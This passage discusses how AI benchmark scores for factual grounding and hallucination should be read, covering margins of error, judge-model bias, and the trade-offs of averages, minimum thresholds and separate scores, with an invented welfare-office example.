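Gemini 3 Pro came first overall because it was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recalling facts and using search. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on Grounding, 74.2 to 69.0. An office that supplies its own guidance for the model to explain would have had reason to prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The contrast between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 is even sharper. Their averages differ by less than a point, but Claude scored 26 points higher on Grounding and 26 points lower on Parametric. Cheng and colleagues say the four parts are more informative when read separately.

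Some differences in the table are too small to show which model is better. Each part's score has a 95% margin of error, which shows how much the score might vary with a different sample of questions. For Grounding, the margins are 2.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 5.2-point gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. For Multimodal, both margins are 3.6 points, so the 0.8-point gap could easily be due to chance. If errors in the four parts are independent, the margin for an overall score is a little over one point, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are effectively tied for second place.

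These margins do not include mistakes by the judges, which may matter more. Cheng and colleagues tested the Grounding judges on 320 responses, of which people had found about 79% fully grounded. Their published figures imply that GPT-5 passed 64% of these responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77%. The average is about 70%, so the judges were too strict overall, by more than four times the usual margin of error. They also missed many ungrounded responses. GPT-5 caught about two-thirds of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash only half. A bias that affects every model equally would leave the ranking unchanged, but the scores are less precise than a margin of two points suggests.

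AA-Omniscience is easier to grade because each question has one short answer. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for some models, the scores hardly changed. Repeating the test doesn't show how scores would vary with other questions, but Artificial Analysis later compared 86 models on the public and private questions in version 1.1. The net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, which is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the public questions.

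### Averages, minimums and separate scores

An invented example shows how combining scores can affect a decision. A welfare office is choosing between two systems that draft decision letters. It tests a sample of letters from each system and records the percentage that pass each check.

| Quality | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 98 | 80 |
| Clarity | 95 | 80 |
| Source support | 90 | 80 |
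| Agreement with records | 57 | 80 |
| Average | 85 | 80 |

System A has the best average score, although 43% of its letters conflict with the applicant's file. Its mistakes will be hard to notice because the letters read well and usually cite the right guidance.

Averages make it easy to rank many systems, reflect improvement on any quality, and partly cancel out random errors in the separate scores. But they also let a point of fluency make up for a point of truth. Changing the formula doesn't easily fix this. If the office leaves out fluency, System A still wins by 80.7 to 80. If it uses the harmonic mean, the kind of average behind F1 and LExT, System A wins by 81 to 80. With the other three qualities weighted equally, System B comes out ahead only if agreement with records counts for more than 38% of the total.

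Real indexes involve similar choices. According to the researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine tests, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience counting for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. If results enter the index as plain percentages, a model that cut its hallucination rate from 57% to 4% would gain less than three points on the index. It could gain as much by improving 18 points on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test that counts for 15%. These weights may suit a general measure of ability, but they make the index a poor guide to whether a model's explanations are true.

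Setting a minimum score for each quality prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on another. If the office requires at least 75 on every quality, System A fails and System B passes. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is stricter and gives a piece of legal work no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This is reasonable for work that a lawyer might file in court, where one invented fact can undermine the rest of the document.

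However, strict rules discard information. When Artificial Analysis launched the original version of the legal test, a task counted as a success only if the work met all its criteria, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 14.2% of tasks. That figure doesn't show whether the model missed one criterion or ten on each of the other tasks. A threshold can also let a tiny difference decide the result, since a system that scored 74 for clarity and 99 for everything else would fail the office's test.

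The margin of error matters most when a score is near the threshold of 75. If the office checked 100 letters from each system, System B's score of 80 for agreement with records has a margin of about eight points, so its true rate could be as low as 72. Checking about 250 letters would reduce that margin to five points. System A's score of 57 has a margin of about ten points, so it is clearly below the threshold.

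A system can also pass every minimum and still produce faults in most of its letters. System B fails each check on 20% of its letters. If the same letters fail every check, 80% pass all four. If each failing letter fails only one check, 20% do. For System A, the share that passes all four must be between 40% and 57%. The office therefore can't tell from the four scores which system produces more faultless letters, and should count those letters directly.

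Reporting each score separately keeps information that averages and thresholds lose. A film website may care most about clarity, while a welfare office can't accept letters that misstate an applicant's income. Developers can also see what to fix, since System A needs to use the file better and System B needs to improve on everything. Artificial Analysis already measures style apart from truth, using a benchmark called AA-PersonalityBench for how models communicate.

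The drawback is that somebody still has to choose a system, and a long table makes it easy to pick whichever score supports the one they prefer. A company selling System A could truthfully advertise its 98 for fluency and omit the 57. The office can guard against this by setting its minimum scores before it sees any results, and by publishing every score with its margin of error and the share of questions each system declined. It can then use an average to choose among the systems that pass.
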